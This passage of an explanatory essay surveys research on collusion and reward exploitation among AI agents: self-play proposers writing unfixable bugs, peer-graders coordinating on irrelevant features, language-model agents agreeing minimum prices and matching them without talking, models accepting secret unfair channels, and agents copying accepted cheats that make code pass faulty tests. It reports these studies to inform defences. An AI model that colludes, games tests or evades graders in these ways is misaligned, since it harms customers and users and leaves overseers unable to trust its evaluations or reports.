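Reinforcement learning makes an output more likely if it earned more reward than comparable outputs. In ordinary self-play, the solver's reward changes the probability of its answers, and the proposer's reward changes the probability of its tasks. If the solver deliberately fails three attempts out of eight, those three earn less than the other five, and training makes them less likely. The extra reward they bring the proposer isn't counted when training updates the solver's answers.

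Sharing weights doesn't change this. Training adds the two roles' updates together, but this doesn't maximise their total reward. To do so, it would also have to credit the solver's answers with the proposer's reward and the proposer's tasks with the solver's reward.

A developer could accidentally supply this missing credit by giving both roles the pair's total reward, or by scoring a task and its answers as one long output. Choosing between saved versions of a model by total reward would also favour a solver that fails at the rate that maximises that total.

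A model could also begin self-play with a habit of helping its copies. Training would work against that habit as long as the solver sometimes succeeded, because successes would receive more reward than deliberate failures. If the solver failed every attempt at some kind of task, training would have no success to reinforce, just as it has none when a critic never exposes an error.

### Bugs that nobody can fix

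*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest analysis of what a clever proposer could do. Wei, Sun and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to put bugs into real software as the proposer and repair them as the solver. The solver gains 1 for a successful repair and loses 1 for a failure, so its average reward is 2s − 1, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The proposer earns 1 − 1.8s if some but not all of eight attempts succeed. It loses 0.8 if all or none succeed, and 1 if the bug fails a set of validity checks.

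For valid bugs that the solver can sometimes fix, these rewards add up to 0.2s. The total hardly varies, so the pair has very little to gain from collusion. But the proposer alone can still defeat the purpose of the training.

Eight attempts aren't enough to reliably distinguish a very hard bug from an impossible one, so the proposer should aim for a solver success rate of about 0.2. The simplest way to guarantee that rate is to write a test that passes at random one time in five. If the rules require a test to give the same result every time, the proposer can make the result depend on the exact text of the solver's code, so that it is repeatable but looks random. If the proposer can't change the tests, it can hide a random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find it. The solver then can't do better than leaving the program unchanged.

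A proposer with less freedom can keep to one narrow kind of task. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, for example, the proposer can add digits whenever the solver improves. This keeps the success rate on target, but the solver learns only long multiplication.

These are all cases of reward exploitation, since a solver held at 20% loses 0.6 per attempt on average. Wei and colleagues derived them from the rules and did not report seeing them in training. They point out that even a very capable proposer might not find such strategies if it didn't know how its training worked.

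Wei and colleagues' model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairing real software. The gain is weak evidence that the incentives are sound, because a proposer rewarded only for passing the validity checks did almost as well. The success rate was probably too noisy a signal for the proposer to learn much from. They recommend basing tasks on a wide range of real software and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions, which means stopping it well before it finds its best strategy.

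### Nonsense in a zero-sum game

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to general instructions, which have no answer key. A reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the solver's answers. The proposer received the negative of the solver's average score, so the game was zero-sum.

In some runs the game degenerated into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". The solver learned to answer most requests with Python code, whether or not that helped, because the reward model scored such answers highly. The solver was exploiting the reward model, and under zero-sum scoring this lowered the proposer's reward.

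Kuba and colleagues responded by adding the same quality score to both roles' rewards. The original model assigned this score, awarding up to seven points for things like a clear instruction and a useful answer. The roles' original rewards still sum to zero, so their combined reward is now twice the quality score.

The test used a small Llama model that had already received ordinary reinforcement learning. That training had given it a 40.9% win rate against the original model, where an even match would give about a third because of ties. Self-play with the quality score raised the win rate to 43.1%, and self-play without it lowered the rate to 40.0%. The effect is small, but it suggests that some common interest between the two roles can help. Common interest also allows collusion, because the roles could maximise their combined reward with easy requests and pleasing answers. Crediting each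 role separately limits this risk, since the proposer still loses when the solver scores well with the reward model.

### Cooperating on a check

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) kept the contest zero-sum and used cooperation only to decide which questions count. The proposer receives an answer, searches a collection of documents and writes a question that leads to that answer. The solver must then search for the answer. The proposer's reward is the solver's failure rate, so without a safeguard it could earn reward by writing questions for which the given answer is wrong.

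Before the contest, the solver therefore tries to answer the question using the documents that the proposer found. If it can't, the question is dropped. The proposer doesn't benefit in the contest from helping the solver pass this check. If it hid the answer in the question's wording, for example, the question would pass the check, but the solver could then use the same hint in the contest and the proposer would lose.

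The check still left a loophole. If the proposer has read five biographies and asks, "Who is the earliest-born individual?", the solver can answer from those five documents but not from an open search. Lu and colleagues made the loophole harder to exploit by mixing in unrelated documents that the proposer hadn't seen.

| Check on the questions | General questions | Questions that need several steps |
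|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 36.7% |
| Proposer's documents only | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| With four unrelated documents | 60.0% | 41.6% |
| With seven unrelated documents | 57.8% | 35.9% |

The percentages are the trained model's accuracy on standard benchmarks. The proposer exploits its reward with both the wrong questions and the biography trick, because it gains only when the solver fails.

The two roles also appear to have competed. When only the solver learned, its success rate in the game soon levelled off near 90% and its benchmark scores later fell. When both learned, the success rate rose and then dipped while the benchmark scores kept improving, as one would expect if the questions were getting harder.

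### Agreeing on wrong answers

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to collusion in these experiments. A proposer wrote short Python programs, and a solver predicted what each program would print. In some runs, the solver earned its reward for correct predictions. In others, it predicted each program's output 16 times, and the reward for each prediction was the fraction of the 16 that gave the same answer.

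They also switched a filter on and off. With the filter on, a program entered the training set only if it ran successfully and printed the same output on two runs. They repeated the experiment in a very simple language in which every valid program has exactly one possible result.

| Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on the simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 14% | 53% |
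| Correct answers | On | 71% | 61% |
| Correct answers | Off | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Agreement | Off | Under 1% | 18–38% |

Without the filter, training runs that rewarded correct answers failed on Python because the training set filled up with programs whose output can change each time they are executed. These programs increased the proposer's reward, which was higher when the solver was wrong. This looks like ordinary reward exploitation. The simple language has no such programs, and accuracy there stayed near its starting level.

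Rewarding agreement caused a different failure. Within about 200 steps on Python, the solver's attempts nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. If we treat the attempts as separate participants, this is collusion without communication, since they all earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer.

In one version, the proposer was rewarded when the solver's answer differed from the program's true output. A shared wrong answer then gave both roles the highest possible reward, so their incentives no longer conflicted. This version collapsed faster than one that compared the solver's answer with the proposer's own claim about the output. Pu and colleagues think this happened because a proposer with access to the true output wrote tidier programs, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to converge.

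### Scoring one output on both sides

Self-play can also fail for an arithmetical reason. When a model plays a symmetric zero-sum game against itself by writing one output for both sides, the trainer scores that output as r for one side and −r for the other, which sum to zero.

Many training methods set how strongly to push each output up or down by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two outputs score 3 and 1 on one side, they score −3 and −1 on the other. The four scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so training pushes the better output up by 1.34 for one side and down by 1.34 for the other. These pushes cancel because they apply to the same text.

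*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this always happens when both scores enter the same group. Normalising the two sides separately wouldn't help here, because their scores would still be mirror images.

The proof doesn't cover proposer-solver training or debate, because each role writes its own text. Where it does apply, the lack of progress might look like a truce, even though neither side is holding back. Nie and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each output once, according to how much either side could gain by changing its strategy.

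### Attackers and defenders

Developers also use self-play to make models safer. An attacker rewrites a request to trick a defender, but has to preserve the request's original meaning. The defender has to answer harmless requests and avoid helping with harmful ones. Some of the requests are harmless because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model as both attacker and defender with opposed rewards, a method they call Self-RedTeam. They proved that in a Nash equilibrium of the basic zero-sum game, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. Refusing earns the defender 0, so if some prompt drew an answer worth less than 0, the attacker would use that prompt and the defender would do better to refuse it. The guarantee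 depends on the model that judges the answers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

On a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, self-play reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-14B from 74% to 37%, while training the defender against a fixed set of attacks reduced it only to 51%. With self-play, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 68% to 21%, but the model also became somewhat worse at following ordinary instructions.

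The attacker doesn't seem to have weakened its attacks to let the defender win. PAIR, an automated attack not used in training, succeeded against the 14B model 11% of the time after training, down from 22% before. The attacks in self-play were also more varied. No tactic made up more than 30% of them, whereas an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks.

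In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's job too easy. The attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker only if the defender mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. The table compares the two reward schemes using illustrative numbers, with the defender's reward first.

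| Answer to a harmful request | Zero-sum reward | Reward for a specific mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Safe alternative | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Harmful help | −1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Gibberish | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Under the new reward, the two roles' combined reward is lower when the defender writes gibberish, so both have an interest in avoiding it. This shared interest is useful because it gives the attacker no reason to spare the defender.

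Paulus and colleagues also use separate models. They warn that with shared weights, training for one role can affect the other, so the attacker might refuse to write attacks. This refusal would look like collusion but would come from safety training that both roles inherited. The standard Llama model did refuse to write attacks, so they used a version without its safety training as the attacker.

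They report that their defender resisted strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models, without becoming less useful. This doesn't show that non-zero-sum rewards are better in general, because their method differs from Self-RedTeam in several ways, such as using separate models and a judge that compares two answers instead of scoring one.

### Remedies that developers have tested

An outside verifier helps most when it also reduces how much the proposer gains from the solver's failures. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes and solves planning problems, such as finding the cheapest production schedule. The proposer supplies each problem as a description in words, a mathematical version and working code. A separate optimisation program then tries to solve the mathematical version, and the proposer gets no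 reward if there is no solution.

For valid problems, the proposer's reward depends on whether its code is correct and how the parts of the problem fit together. The solver's results influence only what kind of structure earns the most. The optimisation program couldn't detect a misleading description, but this reward gives the proposer little to gain from writing one. The reward also worked better than one based on the solver's success rate. The roles share weights and train in turn. Jiang and colleagues see this as an advantage because learning to write valid problems also teaches the model to solve them.

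Filters have to be strict. When Pu and colleagues admitted 20% of the programs that should have failed, the solver's accuracy on Python fell only slightly, from 67% to 65%. When they admitted 40%, it collapsed to 0.4%. A broader average that included other tasks was still slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse. Relaxing the filter later in training also lowered accuracy. In a run that began admitting 5% of bad programs after 150 steps, accuracy had fallen to 42% by step 450, compared with 67% under the strict filter.

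Normalising rewards separately for each role prevents one role's scores from distorting the other's training. Suppose the defender averages 0.6 and the attacker −0.6. Compared with their joint average of 0, a poor defence that scores 0.3 looks good and a strong attack that scores −0.3 looks bad. Comparing each output with its own role's average corrects both mistakes. Liu and colleagues found this critical for training one model on opposite rewards, but it doesn't remove any incentive to collude.

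Separate models prevent training for one role from directly changing the other, but they use more memory and can still exploit a bad reward. *CompassPlay* (2026) used two models, a proposer and a solver, to practise computer-checked mathematical proofs. It rewarded the proposer for theorems that would train the solver in much the same way as a reference theorem. The proposer could see the reference, so it learned to copy it, often changing only the names. After 75 rounds, 96% of the theorems that qualified for the reward were near-copies. Reducing the reward for theorems that resembled the reference brought that share below 0.5%.

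## Can agents grade one another without agreeing on the grades?

Self-play held up best when software could check the answers. No such check exists for essays, research plans or most advice, so developers have models grade one another. The developers then need a way to reward careful grading without knowing the right grades. Peer prediction is a family of rules for doing this, which reward graders according to how their reports compare with those of other graders. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the idea in 2005 for online reviews.

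### Paying for agreement

Under the simplest rule, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls output agreement, a grader earns a point whenever its report matches another grader's. Suppose two graders mark items as good or bad, half the items really are good, and each grader is independently right 80% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

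0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Honest graders therefore earn 0.68 per item. Two graders who always say "good" agree every time and earn 1, without reading anything.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a partial remedy in 2013, which *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) restates and extends. The rule rewards two graders when their reports on the same item agree, and subtracts from that reward when one grader's report on one item agrees with the other's report on a different item. Graders don't know which items the organiser will use for which purpose.

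| What both graders do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always say "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Say "good" if the item contains a list, as half of them do | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

With the correction, graders gain nothing by always giving the same grade. But they can still coordinate on an irrelevant feature, such as whether an answer contains a list, and earn nearly three times as much as honest graders. When there are only two possible grades, no other joint strategy earns more.

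A scale with more grades can also let graders earn more by merging adjacent grades. If a grader who would give an essay 1 out of 5 expects the other grader to give it a 1 or a 2, both can earn more by writing 1 whenever they would have written either. This raises their agreement on the same essay by more than their agreement on different ones. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 marks that students on online courses had given one another. The conditions that rule this out held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more.

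The correlated agreement rule also gives credit for two different grades if they tend to occur together, so graders gain nothing by merging them. Under this rule, no joint strategy scores higher than honest grading if the graders' only information about an item is their opinion of its quality.

### Why no payment rule can exclude coordination

That condition rarely holds, because anyone who glances at an essay can see its length and formatting. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved that no rule based only on the graders' reports can guarantee that honest reports earn the highest reward, unless the rule's designer knows in advance how opinions are distributed.

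The proof starts with two patterns of reports, X and Y, where the rule rewards X at least as much as Y. For some set of items, honest opinions could follow pattern Y while an irrelevant feature follows pattern X. Agents would then get at least as much reward for reporting the feature as for reporting honestly. Reporting the feature is strictly better if forming an opinion takes effort and noticing the feature doesn't.

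According to Gao and colleagues, human participants reported truthfully in some experiments but colluded on uninformative reports in another.

A designer who knows how opinions are distributed can do somewhat better. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2014) observe that honest opinions are rarely unanimous. With four graders, their rule rewards a report mainly when exactly two of the other three match it. Suppose the reward for such a report is 1, other reports get nothing, and the graders are as accurate as before. An honest grader gets 0.33 per item on average, and one who reverses its report while the others stay honest gets 0.15. Four graders who always say "good" get nothing, because each report matches all three of the others.

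But four graders can beat this rule by agreeing that three of them will say "good" and one will say "bad". The three each earn 1 and the dissenter earns 0, so if all four take turns dissenting, each averages 0.75. In a single round, the dissenter would need a bribe to go along.

Jurca and Faltings found that how well a payment rule can prevent collusion depends on who can join the coalition. If every grader can collude and they can pay one another, no payment rule prevents it. If more than half can collude and the rest are honest, no rule makes honesty each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders do. In simulations of 5,000 random cases, resisting coalitions of less than a third of the graders added almost nothing to the cost, but the cost rose steeply for larger ones. A developer whose graders are all copies of one model may be in the worst of these situations, since the copies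 may act as a single coalition with no honest outsiders.

If graders can communicate after reading an item, no reward rule makes honesty strictly best. A grader that already knows all the other reports can work out which report would earn it the most reward, and the answer doesn't depend on its own opinion. Models that grade one another should therefore not see each other's marks before giving their own.

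### Checking some items against the truth

The organiser can break the coordination by finding the true grades of a random sample of items. Suppose it checks a share p of the items and pays 1 for each correct report on a checked item. The corrected agreement rule still determines the pay for unchecked items. The list is unrelated to quality, so graders who rely on it are right half the time.

| What both graders do | Expected pay per item |
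|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.8p + 0.18(1 − p) |
| Report whether there is a list | 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 |

Honesty earns a higher reward once p, the probability that an item is checked, exceeds 0.32/0.62, or about 52%. If the reward for checked items is ten times as large, the threshold falls to 0.32/3.32, or about 10%.

Gao and colleagues noticed that the organiser can do better still by dropping peer prediction and giving a flat reward for every unchecked item. An agent can then earn more only by being right when checked. If careful grading takes no effort, any positive share of checks makes honesty the best strategy. If the effort is equivalent to losing 0.03 points per item, the thresholds are as follows.

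| Pay for a correct checked item | Flat pay for unchecked items | Agreement pay for unchecked items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 56% |
| 10 | 1% | 11% |

Gao and colleagues proved that flat pay never needs more checks than peer prediction, under a condition that every general-purpose rule they knew of satisfied. Peer prediction rewards graders for agreeing, including when they coordinate dishonestly, so the checks have to offset that reward too. With flat pay, a grader's reward doesn't depend on the other graders, which protects against collusion in the same way as a posted price in an auction. Two of the researchers had already used such a system to grade a large university class over three years, and reported that it worked well.

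A flat reward for grading removes only the incentives that the grading reward creates. Graders who are also being graded may still gain by trading high marks, as in the essay example at the start, where a high mark was worth 3 points. If the organiser checks a share p of the marks and gives m points for each checked mark that is accurate, honest grading earns each model pm points on average, and mutual inflation earns it 3. The pair gains nothing by inflating once pm is greater than 3. If 10% of marks are checked, the reward for an accurate one must be more than 30 points.

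The sample also has to represent the items that matter. If the organiser can find true grades only for easy items, graders who can recognise those items can grade them accurately and collude on the rest.

### When the graders are also the candidates

Sometimes a group has to choose a winner from its own members, as when models vote on which of them gave the best answer. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, mention AI alignment as one application of the theory of such votes. Voters who are also candidates have a reason to vote against their strongest rivals. A voting rule is impartial if no member's vote can affect that member's own chance of winning.

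An impartial rule can choose the candidate with fewer votes, even when there are only two candidates. *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (2023) considers two agents, here called X and Y, who vote for each other. Suppose the rule breaks the tie in favour of X. If Y withdraws its vote, impartiality requires Y's own chance of winning to stay the same, so the rule must still choose X, even though X now has no votes and Y has one.

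The problem also occurs in larger groups. According to *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* (2022), Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin proved that when everyone casts one vote, every impartial rule without a lottery sometimes chooses a candidate with no votes or passes over one everybody else voted for.

Lotteries help, and a simple one divides the members at random into voters and candidates, counts only the votes that voters cast for candidates, and chooses the candidate with the most. The most popular member is a candidate half the time, and on average half of its supporters are then voters. The winner therefore has, on average, at least a quarter of the highest number of votes. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) discusses this guarantee.

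Two members, X and Y, can still trade votes, because each one's vote can raise the other's chance. As with the sumo wrestlers, a favour is worth giving if its expected return, qb, is greater than what the giver loses, c. An impartial rule removes the reason to lie about rivals, but it also makes c zero, because voting for a partner can't hurt the voter's own chance. Any prospect of a returned vote, however small, then makes the favour worth giving.

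### Reviewer rings at computer science conferences

Researchers who submit papers to large computer science conferences often review other submissions. *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021) warned that groups of these researchers were gaming the process. Reviewers bid for the papers they want to read, and software assigns papers based on the bids and a measure of expertise. Members of a ring bid for each other's papers and give them high scores.

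Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, describe public posts in which reviewers recruit strangers for such deals. In a single round the deal should fail. A reviewer's own paper benefits only from what the partner writes, so once assigned, each does better by reviewing honestly and avoiding the effort and the risk of punishment. But authors see their own reviews, and major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, so a partner who breaks the deal can lose future favours. Xing and Brian show that the arrangement can last if

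qb ≥ effort + expected penalty + (cost of a bid ÷ chance that the bid succeeds).

This is the condition for trading favours in sumo, adjusted for bids that fail. It also means language models make collusion rings easier to sustain, because they reduce the effort of writing a convincing favourable review.

Conferences can try to prevent collusion rings when they assign papers to reviewers. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies assignments without short review cycles. In a review cycle, each member of a group reviews the next member's paper, and the last reviews the first's. Another approach limits the probability that a given reviewer gets a given paper. Xing and Brian tested both approaches in a simulated conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers.

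Banning pairs of reviewers from reviewing each other's papers at the same conference cut the success rate of simple pairs' bids only from 31% to 26%. The ban doesn't apply when only one partner is assigned the other's paper, so that partner can still do the favour and the other can return it next time. The ban had almost no effect on rings of three or more.

Random assignment cut the success rate of the most effective bidding strategy from 67% to 31%, while honest reviewers' papers matched their expertise 97% as well as before. Random assignment also made it harder for partners to monitor each other. When a reviewer doesn't get a partner's paper, the partner can't tell whether the reviewer bid and was unlucky or never bid. Without randomisation, partners could end a deal after three to five misses in a row, which would deter cheating and rarely punish a faithful partner. Randomisation would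 force them to tolerate seven misses to keep the risk of dropping a faithful partner below 10%, but any limit above five would make it worthwhile for a partner to stop bidding.

That second benefit depends on colluders distrusting each other. Old colleagues, or copies of one model, may not need to monitor each other, and for them randomisation only makes a favour less likely to succeed. The figures also rest on assumptions about quantities that conferences don't publish, such as the value of an accepted paper.

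In the simulation, a two-person deal raised a paper's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. When 5% of reviewers colluded in the most effective way, they displaced 70 honest papers. The papers that swapped places were all near the borderline, so the average quality of accepted papers hardly changed, and a conference that monitored only that average would miss the collusion.

Bids don't reliably reveal collusion rings either. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) found that in one dataset, colluders could be assigned to review up to 30% of their partners' papers without being detected. Newer methods, such as the one in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026), have had to be tested on artificial manipulation because real review data are confidential. In 2026, ICML, a leading machine learning conference, increased the penalty by introducing "cascading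 desk rejections" for abuses that include collusion, so a violation can lead to the rejection of more than one of an author's papers.

### Language models as graders

Some developers have adapted these ideas to language models. In the protocol of *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), each model ranks anonymous answers from all the models, including itself, presented in random order. The protocol isn't impartial, because a model that recognises its own answer can rank it first. Leaving that answer off the model's ballot wouldn't fix this, because the model could still rank its strongest rivals last.

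Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction both to evaluate models and to train them. A small "expert" model estimates how likely model B's answer is, first without seeing model A's answer and then after reading it. Model A's score is

log P(B's answer given A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

An informative answer should make other answers easier to predict, so answers can be scored by how much they help an expert model predict the others. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers that scored well on this measure. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

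Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form the highest-scoring equilibrium, but they assume that each model's report depends only on its own opinion. Reports that depend on a shared irrelevant feature violate that assumption, and the paper acknowledges that the theorems don't cover collusion. In one test with four copies of Llama, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still generally scored better. The deceptive copies were following instructions and were not trying to raise their joint score, so a real coalition might do more damage.

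Most developers ask a model for a verdict, and these verdicts favour models similar to the one judging. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 between the scores judges gave models and the models' similarity to the judge. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One reason is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge.

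Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Among the strongest models, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.42 between judges from different companies, about the same as between Google's own Gemini models. By a standard formula, six judges with that correlation are worth

6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.42) ≈ 1.9

independent ones, which matches the paper's own estimate. Adding five weaker open-weight judges, whose errors were different, raised the figure to 3.8. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, found that the five best agreed with each other more than with people. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.46 with each other and 0.28 with human raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

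### Telling shared bias from collusion

The judges in these four studies had nothing to gain from their verdicts, so the results show shared bias, not collusion. A peer-prediction rule would reward either one. Suppose the two graders in the first example are still right 80% of the time, but their errors have a correlation of 0.42. They now agree on 81% of items, and the corrected rule gives them 0.31 instead of 0.18. If their errors always coincide, they get 0.5, the same as colluders who report whether there is a list. A grader who stops making the shared errors therefore gets a lower reward.

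Training on such a rule could therefore strengthen a bias that arose without collusion, as happened in the self-play runs that rewarded a solver when its attempts agreed with one another. Shared errors may also lead agents to accept each other's unverified work.

A developer can distinguish shared bias from collusion by changing what the grader stands to gain. If a model is equally generous to the same mistake from a model that can't return the favour, the cause is probably bias. If its marks for a partner rise only when the partner can return the favour, that is good evidence of collusion. The two problems need different remedies. Using judges with different weaknesses reduces shared bias, but those judges can still trade favours. Random assignment makes favours harder to trade, though it does nothing about an error that every judge makes. Checking grades against the truth works on both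 problems because it penalises a wrong grade whatever its cause.

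## Do AI agents collude when it pays, and what stops them?

Researchers have studied collusion among software agents longest in pricing games. In the Bertrand game, each agent runs a firm and sets a price every round, and firms with lower prices sell more. Each agent is scored on its absolute profit, so all the firms can do better at once by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which AI agents set prices. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues studied Q-learning agents, simple programs that learn by trial and error how much each price tends to earn. After training together, the agents charged more than competing firms would. A real firm would hesitate to use them because they start by setting prices at random, which language models don't do. In 2024 Sara Fish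 and colleagues instructed GPT-4 agents only to maximise profit, and these also kept prices high, provided they could keep notes. Weaker models struggled to do the same. The 2026 paper's own experiments used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers. It colluded without separate notes, even when instructed not to.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any way to talk, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

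Anthropic links this to how alike the agents are, since agents with the same model and similar information tend to make the same choice. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward. This is mixed evidence for the idea that copies of a model will cooperate because each expects the others to choose as it does.

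High prices alone don't prove collusion, because agents may not know what a competitive price is. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) ran five markets in which competing firms would charge $1.47 and a monopolist $1.93. A pair of GPT-6 Luna agents settled near the monopoly price in three of them and stayed above it in the other two. But agents with no history together also opened above the monopoly price, so Cahyono stopped using the market to test whether collusion persists.

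### Would an agent accept an unfair advantage?

Zeng and Rudzicz, who used a bluffing game to show how much a pair can gain from a private channel, also tested whether agents would choose to have one. They offered a player one of two secret tools: the channel, or a strategic hint that only the player and a partner would see, such as advice not to challenge each other's bluffs. They told the player that the tool was unfair to the other players. The player could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

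Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then removed the words about unfairness and left the tools unchanged.

| Model | Accepts when the offer says "unfair" | Accepts channel, neutral wording | Accepts hint, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 49% |

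Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. This kind of refusal gives an organiser little protection, because an agent that proposes collusion has no reason to call its proposal unfair.

Telling agents to maximise their survival and points explains only part of the result. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 accepted the hint 14% of the time instead of always, but still accepted the channel every time. Removing it made no difference to the eight models with publicly available weights.

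One unwilling player can block many alliances. GPT-4.1 chose Claude as its partner for 97% of the hints it accepted, but Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance. An agent that knew which players were likely to agree would probably form more alliances.

### Plans that agents don't carry out

*Colosseum* tested how two agents on a team would use a private channel between them. All the agents on the team had instructions to serve it as they divided up work, such as software repairs or hospital patients.

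They measured collusion in both actions and messages. For actions, they calculated how much more each agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair has an advantage if this shortfall is smaller for its members than for the other agents. For messages, another language model rated how collusive the conversation was, from 0 to 5.

| What the pair received | Models where its advantage rose | Models where its messages scored at least 1 point higher |
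|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Channel and instructions to maximise the pair's reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first row is weak evidence that a channel alone causes collusion, because about half of the models would show some increase by chance even if the channel had no effect. The second row shows more clearly that most models can collude when asked to.

The two measures were barely correlated. If anything, models with more collusive messages gained slightly less advantage. Some pairs made plans to favour themselves but then chose ordinary actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper".

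Sometimes the colluders lacked the power to carry out their plans. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually got what they wanted, while coalitions of department agents often had no useful move. An organiser who only reads messages may therefore flag harmless pairs and miss harmful ones. The agents that control something the others need are also worth watching most closely.

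### How cheating spreads without an agreement

Agents can pick up a forbidden practice from each other without agreeing to do so. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The rules forbade tailoring code to particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its program pass the faulty test.

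Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68.

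When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Most of these experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and results differed for other models. After one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did, so which models copy cheats more may depend on the task.

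Vaid also planted a cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within a single conversation, though, agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

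The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar spread among agents that shared a library of accepted work.

This isn't quite collusion, because an agent gains nothing from a teammate's cheating, but match-fixing could spread through a league in the same way. If a fixed match stands in the public results, other entrants can see how to fix one and may conclude that the organiser will tolerate it.

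### Written bans and enforced fines

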